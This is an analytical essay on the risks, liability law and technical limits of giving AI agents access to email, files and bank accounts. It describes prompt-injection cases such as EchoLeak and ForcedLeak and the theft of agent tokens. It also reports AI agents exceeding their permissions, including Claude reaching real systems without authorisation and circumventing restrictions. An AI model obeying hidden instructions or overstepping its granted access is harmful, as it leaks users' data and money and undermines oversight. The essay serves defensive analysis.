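*When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes several flaws of this kind in business products. Kolhe works at Okta, a company that sells software for managing access. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker could email hidden instructions to an employee, and Copilot could then leak data from the company's files even if the employee never opened the email. A month later, Johann Rehberger found that an agent connected to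 the chat service Slack could leak files through Slack's automatic link previews. In September, Noma Security reported ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's agent product. An attacker could submit instructions through a public web form and have data sent to an expired web address that cost $5 to buy and was still on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses.

Kolhe presents these as vulnerabilities and gives no figures for losses. In the Slack case, the data left through a convenience feature that few users would think of as a way to send files, so it can be hard to establish that an agent cannot leak data.

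### Stolen credentials

An agent's access tokens can be stolen even if the agent makes no mistake. An agent with standing permission has to store its tokens somewhere, often on its developer's servers with the tokens of many other customers. A thief who copies them can use them directly with the mail or storage provider. Unless the provider ties each token to a particular program or device, it can't distinguish the thief from the agent.

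This happened in 2025 to companies that used Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for marketing. According to the law-firm alert *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June. They stole the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services, including Salesforce, where companies keep customer records, and Google Workspace.

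*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves then exported large volumes of data from companies' Salesforce accounts, from 8 August until at least 18 August, and searched it for passwords and keys to further systems. On 9 August they also used stolen tokens to access the email of a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce on 20 August. Google, where Larsen and colleagues work, told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

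How long the tokens stayed valid mattered. If the thieves had them by the end of June, the tokens still worked more than five weeks later. Narrower access limited the damage in one respect, because the thieves could get into only the mailboxes a customer had connected to Drift, not others at the same company. A thief who took the household assistant's tokens would get both the mailbox and the drive, and could search ten years of email for more passwords.

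### How much granted access goes unused

The largest measurement of excess access comes from workplaces. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) and Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) present a joint study of 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in business software. Over 90 days, workers used 4% of the permissions they held. Both companies have an interest in the result because Oso sells tools for controlling what agents may do and Cyera sells data security.

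A large part of the 96% of permissions that went unused belonged to accounts that nobody opened, since in most applications only 4 in 100 workers did anything during the 90 days. Those who did use an application left 83% of their permissions unused, which is probably a better guide to how much excess access an active user has. A permission also counts as used after a single use, so someone who may read 1,000 documents and reads one has used that permission in full. When records are counted instead of permissions, workers opened 9% of the sensitive data they could reach, and 31% of workers could change or delete such data.

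Ninety days is also a short window. The household user may need her tax folder only once a year, so her access to it would count as unused for most of the year. Oso notes that its data comes from companies that already invest in tools to manage access, so the results may differ at other companies.

The study is about people, but Oso and Cyera predict that agents will use the permissions people leave unused, and at machine speed. They did not measure this, and Oso labels its comparison of a human team with an agent as illustrative. Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in about a fifth of runs, on tasks designed to invite it, which is far from using everything they can reach. Even if the prediction is wrong, an employer who gives an agent a copy of an employee's permissions also gives it the 83% that the employee never uses. Those permissions are then available to a thief or to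 anyone who gets a hidden instruction past the agent.

Excess access also builds up over time. Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer of the IT company SHI, says in IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* that this usually happens when people open permissions to solve one specific problem and forget to close them.

### The largest loss in the household

Under full access, the household user can lose at most the $24,000 in her accounts, plus the unused limit on her card if it is a credit card. A debit card on the current account adds nothing to this total. These are losses before any refund, which depends on the law and the banks.

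Suppose the assistant can pay only through a channel with a $150 cap, enough to cover the $120 bill. The largest possible loss depends on whether the cap applies to each payment or to the monthly total. If it applies to each payment and the number of payments is unlimited, 160 payments could empty both accounts of their combined $24,000. A monthly cap would limit the loss to $1,800 a year.

| What the assistant may pay | Largest loss from one payment | Largest loss over a year |
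|---|---|---|
| Anything in the accounts | $24,000 | $24,000, plus any money she adds |
| $150 per payment, any number of payments | $150 | $24,000, plus any money she adds |
| $150 per month | $150 | $1,800 |
| $150 in total | $150 | $150 |

A thief who wanted to stay unnoticed would probably get less than the $1,800 a year that the monthly cap allows. The assistant has to keep paying the $120 electricity bill, which leaves $30 a month, or $360 a year. If the thief took more, the bill would go unpaid and the electricity company would send a reminder. The account owner might not see it if the assistant can also change her mail filters.

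The cap works only if the bank or card issuer enforces it and the assistant has no other way to pay. If the assistant also has her bank password, it can get around a cap on the card. A payment cap also doesn't protect her information. Someone with the passport scan and the tax returns could try to borrow in her name, and the loss could exceed the balance of her accounts. To reduce that risk, she has to limit the assistant's access to the mailbox and the drive.

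### What broad access is worth, and how rare serious harm is

Broad access lets an assistant handle requests that the user didn't foresee and combine accounts in ways that a narrower tool can't. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the day's stated goals. One of the seven was reading bank activity to help with a trip budget, which many travellers would welcome. Despite its warnings, Oso also acknowledges that organisations grant broad access to avoid blocking work.

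Serious harm also appears to be rare in the records searched so far. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, including evaluations and training runs. An automated scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. Claude found the four serious incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity. In all four, Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during a cybersecurity test. It had been given a target to attack and told that the test was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

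The rate of four incidents in 481 million runs understates the risk, since many of those runs gave Claude no opportunity to do this kind of harm. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet found three of the four incidents, or one in 47,000. Neither rate is an estimate of the risk when an assistant pays someone's bills, since that task doesn't involve asking it to attack anything.

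*Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's figures on less dramatic behaviour, from its monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview. The model circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. If those limits held for a household assistant producing 100 responses a day, it would circumvent a restriction fewer than four times a year and make an unauthorised data transfer less than once in thirteen years. Household use may differ a good deal from the use Anthropic monitored.

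Surveys of businesses produce much higher figures. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) found that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations, and that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned the survey. The two kinds of figure are compatible, because an organisation counts towards the 53% even if its agents overstepped in only one of a million tasks.

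The better savings rate from the previous section would earn the household user $600 a year. If she could get that money only by granting the assistant full access, she would come out ahead financially, on average, as long as the chance of losing all $24,000 stayed below 2.5% a year. Nothing in the available figures suggests the risk is that high. But an assistant that can only read the balance can also tell her about the better rate, and she can make the transfer herself. Full access then saves her a few minutes. If she values those at $10, granting it is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of losing everything is below about one in 2,400.

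## Who pays when an agent oversteps, and how have banks responded?

The household user could lose $24,000 before any refund. In the United States, her right to a refund depends mainly on the payment method. The federal rules known as Regulation E cover debit cards and electronic transfers from consumer bank accounts, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. Both protect customers well against theft but much less well against losses caused by a helper they chose.

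### Debit cards and bank transfers

Suppose a thief steals the user's bank password and empties both accounts. If she reports it within two business days of learning of the theft, she loses at most $50. If she takes longer, she can lose up to $500. Beyond that, she is liable only for what the thief takes more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the thefts, and only if she still hasn't reported them. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the bank can't charge her anything unless it has given her the required disclosures. If the case goes to court, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorised.

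These limits apply only to an "unauthorized electronic fund transfer". *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, defines this as a transfer that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit. If the consumer gave that person an "access device", the person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make them. An access device is a card, code or other means the consumer can use to start a transfer, so a bank password is one.

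According to the official commentary, a consumer who gives an access device and some authority to a person "such as a family member or co-worker" is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority. This is so even though an agent that goes beyond its instructions lacks actual authority under agency law. If a user lends her brother her debit card for $50 of groceries and he buys a $500 television for himself, the bank owes her nothing. The same rule seems to apply if she gives an AI assistant her bank password and it pays $1,200 instead of $120.

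The brother is a person, though, and the assistant isn't. Regulation E defines a person as a natural person or an organisation, such as a corporation. This looks like a gap that might help the user, but it probably doesn't:

- If a court treats the assistant as a tool, the user made the transfer herself. The official comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, lean this way. They make whoever employs an automated program responsible for its results.
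- If a court looks through the software to the company that runs it, the company is a person. But the user furnished her password to that company, so the exception applies.
- If a court decides that no person initiated the transfer, the transfer doesn't meet the definition of an unauthorised one.

She bears the loss under each interpretation. Who acted matters more when an outsider is involved, or when the user never handed over the means of payment.

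| What happens | Who probably bears the loss under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| The assistant has her bank password and pays too much | The user |
| A thief steals the password from the assistant's developer and takes $5,000 | The bank, apart from her share of up to $50 or $500 if she reports it in time |
| A hidden instruction in an email leads the assistant to send $5,000 to a stranger | Unclear |
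| She gave read-only access to the bank, and the assistant resets the password through her mailbox and makes a payment | Unclear |

In the second case, she never furnished anything to the thief. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised even when someone tricks the consumer into handing over the access device, and a transfer made after a theft from the developer seems at least as clearly unauthorised.

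The hidden instruction is a harder case because the wording supports two answers. If the attacker initiated the transfer, he is a stranger with no authority and the bank should refund her. If the assistant initiated it, the loss is hers because she gave it the password. An attack of this kind could easily cost more than an ordinary mistake such as overpaying the electricity company, where she can ask the company to return the difference.

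In the password-reset case, she can argue that she never furnished the password, so the exception doesn't apply. The bank can reply that the assistant was her tool, or that she gave it access to her mailbox, which was enough to get the password.

To withdraw the assistant's permission under Regulation E, she has to notify the bank, though this doesn't recover money that has already left her account. Disconnecting the assistant in the developer's app may stop it from making payments, but if it has kept a copy of her password, she may still be liable for what it does until she tells the bank.

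### Credit cards

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder receives no benefit. The official commentary includes nearly the same family-member rule as Regulation E. A cardholder who gives someone her card and some authority to use it is liable if that person exceeds the authority, until she notifies the card issuer. So a credit card gives her little extra protection against the overstep itself.

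A credit card gives the customer more protection than a debit card in a dispute over a purchase. She can challenge a charge for goods that she didn't accept, or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, by writing to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows it. She can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. With a debit card, the money has already left her account, and Regulation E gives her no equivalent right over the quality or delivery of goods. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have their own dispute procedures, which often cover debit cards too. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) makes the same distinction between credit and debit cards for purchases by AI agents.

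The credit card is clearly better if the assistant orders a $900 dishwasher that never arrives. But if the dishwasher arrives as described and nobody in the house wanted it, she mostly depends on the shop's returns policy, whichever card she used.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU's PSD2 directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If the payment involved a lost or stolen card or misused login details, the bank can make her bear at most £35 of the loss in the UK or €50 in the EU. A record that somebody used the right password doesn't by itself prove that she consented.

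This sounds better for a user whose agent has overstepped, because she never consented to that payment. But she can lose the protection if she is grossly negligent in keeping her login details safe, and a bank would probably argue that giving them to an AI developer is grossly negligent. The bank may also argue that she agreed to treat use of the correct codes as consent. The British rule for credit cards resembles the American one. Under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a cardholder can be liable without limit for use by someone who acquired the card with her consent.

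Two features of the European system make the problem less common. Most online payments require a second proof of identity tied to the amount and the payee, though small, recurring and some other payments are exempt. An agent that has only a password therefore can't send $5,000 to a stranger unless the user confirms it or the agent can read the codes. The law also recognises licensed payment initiation services, which start payments from a customer's account with the customer's consent. If one of them causes an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer first and then recovers the money from the service, so the customer doesn't have to work out which company made the mistake.

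Britain also has a scheme under which banks reimburse consumers whom a fraudster has deceived into paying, normally up to £85,000. It is unclear whether the scheme applies when the fraudster deceives a consumer's AI agent without the consumer's knowledge.

### Autumn 2026

US banks began to restrict agents in October. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Meta's September launch of a personal assistant called Muse added to concerns about bots moving idle cash out of bank deposits. JPMorgan Chase announced on its third-quarter results call that it would block AI agents from client accounts, citing the risk of thousands of "rogue agents". It is building its own tools to protect customers and won't let outside agents operate in its systems until they are ready.

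On 14 October Bank of America told CNBC that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. It wants a human to approve money leaving an account. Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or carry out transactions, but its customers can still give certain data-sharing providers limited, read-only access.

By 19 October, four of the biggest US banks were turning away agents that used a customer's login, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). The dividing line, which FDX calls the actuation boundary, is between reading data and moving money. Banks already had experience with read access, which budgeting apps such as Quicken have long had.

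*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 22 October, explained some of the alarm. People familiar with the matter said major banks were finding third-party agents inside customer accounts. Some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Morgan Stanley had begun to block outside agents, though its spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

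"Unauthorised" can mean that the bank hasn't agreed to the agent's access or, more seriously, that the agent acts against its own user's wishes. In most of the cases, the customer had given the agent their login and permission to use it, and only the bank had not agreed. Mills similarly says in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that many of the cases are customers who share a password against the bank's terms. Mills gives no count of the more serious cases, and many banks can't tell the two kinds apart because they can't see whether the user directed the activity. The reports therefore show that agents are accessing accounts, but not how often they act against their users' wishes.

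### The November terms

Banks can't count on blocking agents because they can't reliably detect them. In November, several banks also changed their terms to establish who pays when an agent gets through.

JPMorgan and Bank of America changed their terms first, followed by PNC and Citizens, and then Citi in the week of 20 November, according to a Korean news report, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). Under Citi's new terms, if a customer gives an outside company's agent access to her account, the bank treats everything the agent does as her own act, and she is responsible even if someone hacks the agent. PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) describes the same update as a caution against using such agents on the bank's website and app.

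Wells Fargo's updated online access agreement took effect on 24 November. The bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". Customers are responsible for managing the tool's access, and the bank reserves the right to block some tools. The agreement itself, quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), is blunter: an agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification", and customers use agents "AT YOUR OWN RISK". The agreement covers about 70 million digital banking customers.

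The terms are less new than the headlines suggested. Citi's earlier online agreement, *Terms & Conditions*, already forbade customers to let "any person" use their codes and treated any access with valid codes as "duly authorized", whoever used them. The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* made customers responsible for all their human delegates' actions, "including those you did not want or intend". It was doubtful whether that clause, which covered persons with authority over an account, also covered software, and the new section removes that doubt.

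The May agreement also lets a Wells Fargo customer give another person access as a delegate. Each delegate enrols with a separate username and password, and the customer can choose between "View Only" and "View and Transact". The household user could therefore let her sister see the balance without letting her spend it. If she gives an AI agent her own password, she can't make that choice, and she bears the same responsibility.

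The terms are probably not fully enforceable. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements, forbids agreements that waive the rights it gives consumers. If a thief steals a customer's password from the assistant's developer and uses it to make a transfer that counts as unauthorised, Citi's clause on hacked agents can't take away her refund. Wells Fargo's May agreement allows for such limits by making customers solely responsible for delegates "unless prohibited by applicable law". The new clauses probably matter most where the regulation is unclear, as with hidden instructions. Customers who read that they are responsible for everything may also not ask for refunds to which they are entitled, and no court would review those cases.

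According to Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, the banks tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. Customers may have more legal protection with a bank's assistant than with an outside one. Under Regulation E's commentary, they aren't liable for erroneous transfers that a bank's employee initiates, and a court might extend this to a bank's software. Wells Fargo's November summary suggests that the bank would resist this, at least in part. The summary makes customers responsible for the actions of people they let into their accounts, including actions taken through Wells Fargo's AI tools.

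### Security or cheap deposits?

The banks say they restrict agents because of security and unsettled liability, and both concerns are real. Agents that log in with customers' passwords weaken the signals that banks use to detect fraud. The law on hidden instructions is unclear enough that a bank can't predict which losses it will have to refund. According to Albu, regulators privately welcomed the restrictions, and officials think the law may need clarifying on how customers authorise agents and who is liable.

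Critics point to a different motive for banks, which is to keep deposits that earn customers little or no interest. Many households leave money in such accounts because moving it is a nuisance. The chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that assistants could automatically move this cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%, compared with 0.1% for the average US checking account. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on those would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined annual earnings.

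The $47 billion is better treated as an upper limit than a forecast, because it is what the banks would pay if they had to offer 3% on every dollar. Some of that money belongs to customers who need it at hand or wouldn't use an agent. If agents forced the banks to pay 3% on a quarter of it, the cost would be about $12 billion, still a strong reason for banks to dislike agents. For the household user, 3% on the $4,000 in her current account is $120 a year.

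Banks that let agents read accounts but not move money could be worried about theft, losing deposits, or both. A read-only agent can't send money to a stranger, and a customer whose agent only tells her about a better rate will often do nothing. What banks allow once they have their safeguards will be better evidence of which motive matters more. If they let a well-tested outside agent pay bills but not transfer savings to the customer's own account at another bank, security would be a poor explanation, because the money would stay in her name. If a bank's own assistant never mentioned a competitor's rate, that would also suggest the bank was worried about deposits.

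Apollo's economist argued that widespread use of such agents could affect the wider financial system, as well as bank profits, by eroding the cheap deposits that fund bank lending. That may be a reason for regulators to prepare for faster-moving deposits, but it is a weak reason to stop a customer from using an agent to move her own money, since she is free to move it by hand.

### Should the AI developer pay?

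A New York enforcement attorney proposed that AI providers bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, speaking at a conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks (PYMNTS reported the panel on 19 November). Providers can do the most to prevent these losses, because they train or choose the model, decide when it needs approval, and can test it on thousands of tasks. The user can do little except watch, and a bank may see what the agent spent but not what the user allowed.

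The promise would also spread the losses across all customers. If one customer in 10,000 lost $24,000 in a year, a developer could cover those losses for $2.40 per customer. That rate is only an illustration, since nobody has published a reliable one for household agents. If serious losses are as rare as developers suggest, the promise would be cheap to make, and a developer's refusal to make it would give customers reason to suspect that the risk is higher.

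The main difficulty is proving that the agent exceeded its instructions. An instruction like "Handle my household admin" leaves room for dispute, and a user who regrets a purchase has a reason to say she never allowed it. The developer would have the conversation log, but she might not. Blanket permission makes proof harder for both sides, so developers who had to pay would have reason to ask for clearer limits. Signed payment mandates would help because they record what the user allowed in a form that others can check.

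A developer could also be liable when the bank is at fault, for example if the bank executes an unusual $5,000 transfer at three in the morning without checking it. The European arrangement for payment initiation services seems to me the better model, because the customer doesn't have to wait for the parties to settle who is liable before she gets her money back.

### May a user delegate whatever she may do herself?

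The dispute over losses rests on a more basic question, which is whether a bank may refuse to deal with an agent at all. The argument for the user is that the agent uses only privileges she already has, so a bank that must accept an instruction she types needs a reason to refuse the same instruction from her software. Banks already have to deal, within limits, with a person who holds her power of attorney.

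Zhang and Xu defend a qualified version, which they call a delegation right. The user must be able to revoke the right, and the agent acts under her identity and can't do more than her account allows. The right doesn't let the agent bypass security systems, ignore traffic limits or expose other people's data. Zhang and Xu set these limits because software acting for the user can affect others differently than she would by hand. Automated use can strain the bank's systems, confuse its fraud detection and reveal information about the people she pays.

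They compare three arrangements in an economic model. If the platform (here, the bank) has full control, it can shut out an agent after the user and the developer have invested in making it work, so both invest too little. If the user has full control, the developer has too little reason to prevent harm to others. The third arrangement, which they call certified delegation, protects access for agents that meet a verifiable standard and lets the platform refuse the rest. The standard would include explicit authorisation, a record that others can audit, and collecting no more data than necessary.

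The simulations illustrate the model and don't estimate its effects in any real market. In the model, the case for platform control is also stronger where identity and harm to third parties matter most, which describes banking fairly well. But certification would separate the two motives behind the October restrictions, since a bank could no longer refuse an agent merely because it was software. An assistant that used a shared password and had permission worded as "full access" would probably fail the certification standard.

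American law gives users a stronger claim to share their account data than to delegate payments. Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act requires financial companies to give consumers their account data on request, subject to the CFPB's rules. The Act defines "consumer" to include an agent or representative acting for that person. Section 1033 does not similarly require companies to accept payment instructions from software.

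The leading court case on delegation is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things for her. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against unauthorised computer access, and accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an assistant working for a user has the user's permissions. In March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, found that Comet probably entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, and ordered Perplexity to keep it out of the password-protected parts of the site. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, paused the order later that month. The injunction was preliminary and didn't finally decide whether a customer's permission is enough.

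An earlier Ninth Circuit decision makes Perplexity's position difficult. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), users had let Power Ventures into their Facebook accounts, but the court held that their consent was no longer enough once Facebook had told the company to stop. The judges compared the company to a man who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank could eject him even though his friend had given him permission to open the box.

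The comparison helps platforms less than it seems to, because the bank in it has an obvious safety reason to turn away an armed visitor. For agents, the most important part of the dispute is whether a platform may also turn away a visitor who is unarmed and merely inconvenient. If courts let platforms refuse for any reason, a bank could order a developer to stop accessing customers' accounts and sue it for continuing, even if every customer involved had given permission.

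## How can an agent's access be narrowed?

When a bank or mail provider allows an agent into an account, someone still has to decide how much of the account the agent can access. Some methods limit what the access token permits, some keep the password from the agent, and some check each action the agent attempts.

Models don't reliably choose the least powerful tool that will do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios, in which six of the models picked a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. The software around the model often fails to catch this. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits several frameworks for building agents and finds that they control which tools an agent gets but don't, by default, check whether the agent is allowed to make a particular call.

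### Tokens for a single task

South and colleagues propose extending OAuth with a signed credential that names the agent, the user it acts for and what it may do. For the electricity bill, the household user could issue one that allows a payment of up to $150 to the electricity company and expires on Friday. When the assistant presents it, the payment service can see that software is acting for her, and can refuse a payment of $1,200. She could also keep separate credentials for work and home, so that the assistant can't use her work documents to fill in personal forms.

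The limit then applies even if a hidden line in an email overrides the agent's instructions, as long as the service enforces it and somebody has correctly translated the account holder's wishes into it. South and colleagues offer a design, example uses and a legal analysis, but no figures for how many attacks the design stops or how many legitimate tasks it blocks.

Existing tokens are often too coarse to narrow an agent's access. *OAuthHub* (2026) examines how apps use Google accounts and concludes that Google's scopes are not detailed enough, so apps fetch raw data and filter it themselves. It proposes a local data hub as a remedy.

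Ibrahim and Li point out a different weakness in more detailed tokens: a token's contents are fixed once the provider issues it, while agents come up with actions that nobody listed in advance. If the electricity company moves its payments to another firm's website, a token for the old website is useless and the user needs a new one. The contract-like terms Ibrahim and Li propose, such as "expires in 10 seconds", are meant to avoid this.

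The expiry date can also be too late. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each call correctly and keeping access minimal for as long as a permission lasts. If the assistant pays the bill on Tuesday and the token lasts until Friday, the token can be misused for three more days, even if every call was legitimate. It would be better for the token to expire when the payment clears.

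### Tokens that can only lose power

An agent often passes part of a job to another agent, which shouldn't receive more access than it needs. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014), by researchers at Google and two universities, describes a token design that enforces this limit mathematically. The tokens, also called macaroons, improve on cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites.

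Suppose the household user's bank issued such tokens. The bank keeps a secret key K. It gives her a token with a public identifier, id, and a signature

s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

HMAC is a standard function that combines a key and a message into a short code, from which nobody can feasibly work back to the key. To add a restriction c₁, such as "payee is the electricity company", her software computes

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

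and then discards s₀. It adds a limit of $150 and a deadline of Friday midnight in the same way, each time using the last signature as the key for the next. The assistant receives the identifier, the three restrictions and the final signature.

When the assistant asks the bank to pay $120, the bank recomputes the chain from K, confirms that the final signature matches, and checks the request against every restriction. A request for $1,200 fails the second restriction. If the assistant deletes that restriction, the signature no longer matches, and it can't compute a valid one because it never had the earlier signatures. It can still add restrictions without contacting the bank, for example to give a helper agent a version that only allows it to check whether the payment has cleared.

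A restriction can also require recent proof from a third party. For example, the bank might accept the token only with a recent confirmation from a service that tracks withdrawn permissions, showing that the user hasn't withdrawn this one. The user could then cancel the token before Friday.

The design guarantees that passing a token on can't add to its power, provided the bank keeps its key secret and understands and enforces every restriction. Anyone who copies a token can use it within its limits, but a thief who copied this one could do little except pay her electricity bill. Birgisson and colleagues measured a prototype years before language-model agents existed, so their work can't show how many of an agent's tasks such tokens would block.

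Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a newer system that combines Macaroons with automatic selection of the permissions a task needs. The mathematics prevents later agents from widening the selection, but it can't correct one that was too wide at the start.

### A custodian for the password

A token still gives the agent something it can use more than once. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, want agents to have no such "reusable authority". They cite an audit of 17,022 add-on skills for agents that found leaks of credentials in 520 of them, about 3%. Under their protocol, a separate program called a custodian stores the password in encrypted form and carries out only operations that the user has approved. The electricity payment would go like this:

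1. The assistant makes the payment request it would make anyway, but with a reference where the password would go. The reference gives it no power over the account.
2. The custodian puts the request into a standard form, with the account, payee, amount, deadline and number of uses. It adds a random number that works only once and sends both to the user's phone.
3. The phone shows her the operation, and she approves it with a passkey, a credential on her device that she unlocks with a fingerprint or PIN. In the same step, the passkey signs the operation and releases a key that the custodian needs to unlock the password.
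4. The custodian checks the signature, the random number and the deadline. It then unlocks the password and makes the payment itself.
5. The assistant receives only the result, such as a receipt.

The signature covers a code that, leaving out a fixed label, has the form

β = H(r, H(o))

where o is the operation, r is the random number, and H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint. If the assistant changes $120 to $1,200 after she has approved, the fingerprint changes and the custodian rejects the request. European banks already tie a customer's approval to an amount and payee in a similar way, but there the customer deals with the bank herself.

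Yu and colleagues prove that an agent can't obtain the password or carry out an operation outside the approved bounds, even if an attacker controls it completely. The proof assumes that the phone displays the operation faithfully, that the standard form includes every detail that matters, and that nobody breaks into the custodian while it is running. Their remedy for such a break-in is special hardware. The protocol can't stop the user from approving a bad payment that her phone displays correctly.

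In the paper's test, a request through the custodian took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct call. The test left out the slowest step, a person approving the request on a phone, because software stood in for the passkey. The paper leaves the overhead of real approvals to future work.

The user can approve a list of operations with one signature. For low-risk operations that repeat, such as reading the inbox, she can sign a grant that allows unlimited uses until it expires. But a custodian that protects the mailbox password still passes the assistant the emails it is allowed to read, including any that contain password-reset links for other accounts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a result can give the assistant further access in this way, and they leave it to whoever sets the limits to decide what results may contain. A standing grant for mail should therefore exclude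 login codes and reset links.

### Rules checked at every call

Another approach leaves the agent's tools in place but checks each call before it runs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) compares every call with a list of rules about the tool and its inputs, and blocks any call that no rule allows. One rule might let the agent search for mail from the electricity company, and another might allow payments of up to $150 to that company.

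A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. For the electricity bill, they might allow only the mail search. Once the agent has found the bill, the model proposes a rule that allows the payment. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions, then checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A(P) is the set of calls the old rules allow and A(P′) the set the new rules allow. If every newly allowed call was already allowed, Progent applies the change automatically. If not, as with the payment rule, the change needs approval. Later, Progent can reduce the limit from $150 to $120 without asking, because that only removes permissions.

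Suppose the bill also contains a hidden instruction to forward the passport scan. No rule allows the agent to send mail, so the call fails, and the agent receives an explanation and carries on with the payment. Even if the instruction causes the model that writes the rules to add one for sending mail, the solver will identify that rule as an expansion.

Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. The agents remained about as good at their legitimate tasks. In these tests, Progent automatically approved every expansion of the agent's access, to imitate a careless user. When a human reviewer rejected suspicious expansions, the rate on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions, so a reviewer would have had fairly little to do.

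These results come mostly from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The benefit is smaller for models that already resist attacks, such as Claude Sonnet 4, where the attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. The AgentDojo test also let agents freely use read-only tools that Shi and colleagues considered non-sensitive, so it is better evidence about unauthorised actions than about unnecessary reading. Most of its attacks needed a tool call that the user's task didn't. A fake bill directing $120 to a fraudster is harder to block, because the user wants a bill paid. Progent can stop it only if the rule names the right account, and Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within what a task needs.

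*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that hostile text could cause an update to loosen them. To guard against incorrect or missing rules, users and developers can write permanent rules that take priority over those for each task. The household user could forbid all payments over $200, and no later rule written by the model could override that. The solver protects against loosened rules only if whoever approves expansions reads them.

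### Rules written without reading the mail

Conseca, the system described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), avoids the problem of hostile updates by never showing outside content to the model that writes the rules. The model receives the user's request and information the developer trusts, such as email addresses, file names and the date. It writes rules for that request, with a reason for each, and ordinary software enforces them.

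In one example, a user, Alice, asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The rules allow it to send mail from Alice to addresses at her company if the subject contains "urgent", and forbid it to delete anything. For the electricity bill, the rules could name the payee if the user's saved payees count as trusted. They couldn't base a payment limit on the amount in the email, so they would need another source, such as the user's earlier payments. An email announcing new bank details couldn't change the payee, even if it was genuine.

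Tsai and Bagdasarian ran an agent five times on 20 file and email tasks. This is how many it completed on average:

| Rules | Tasks completed, of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed rules that allow everything except deletion | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| Fixed rules that forbid all changes | 0 |

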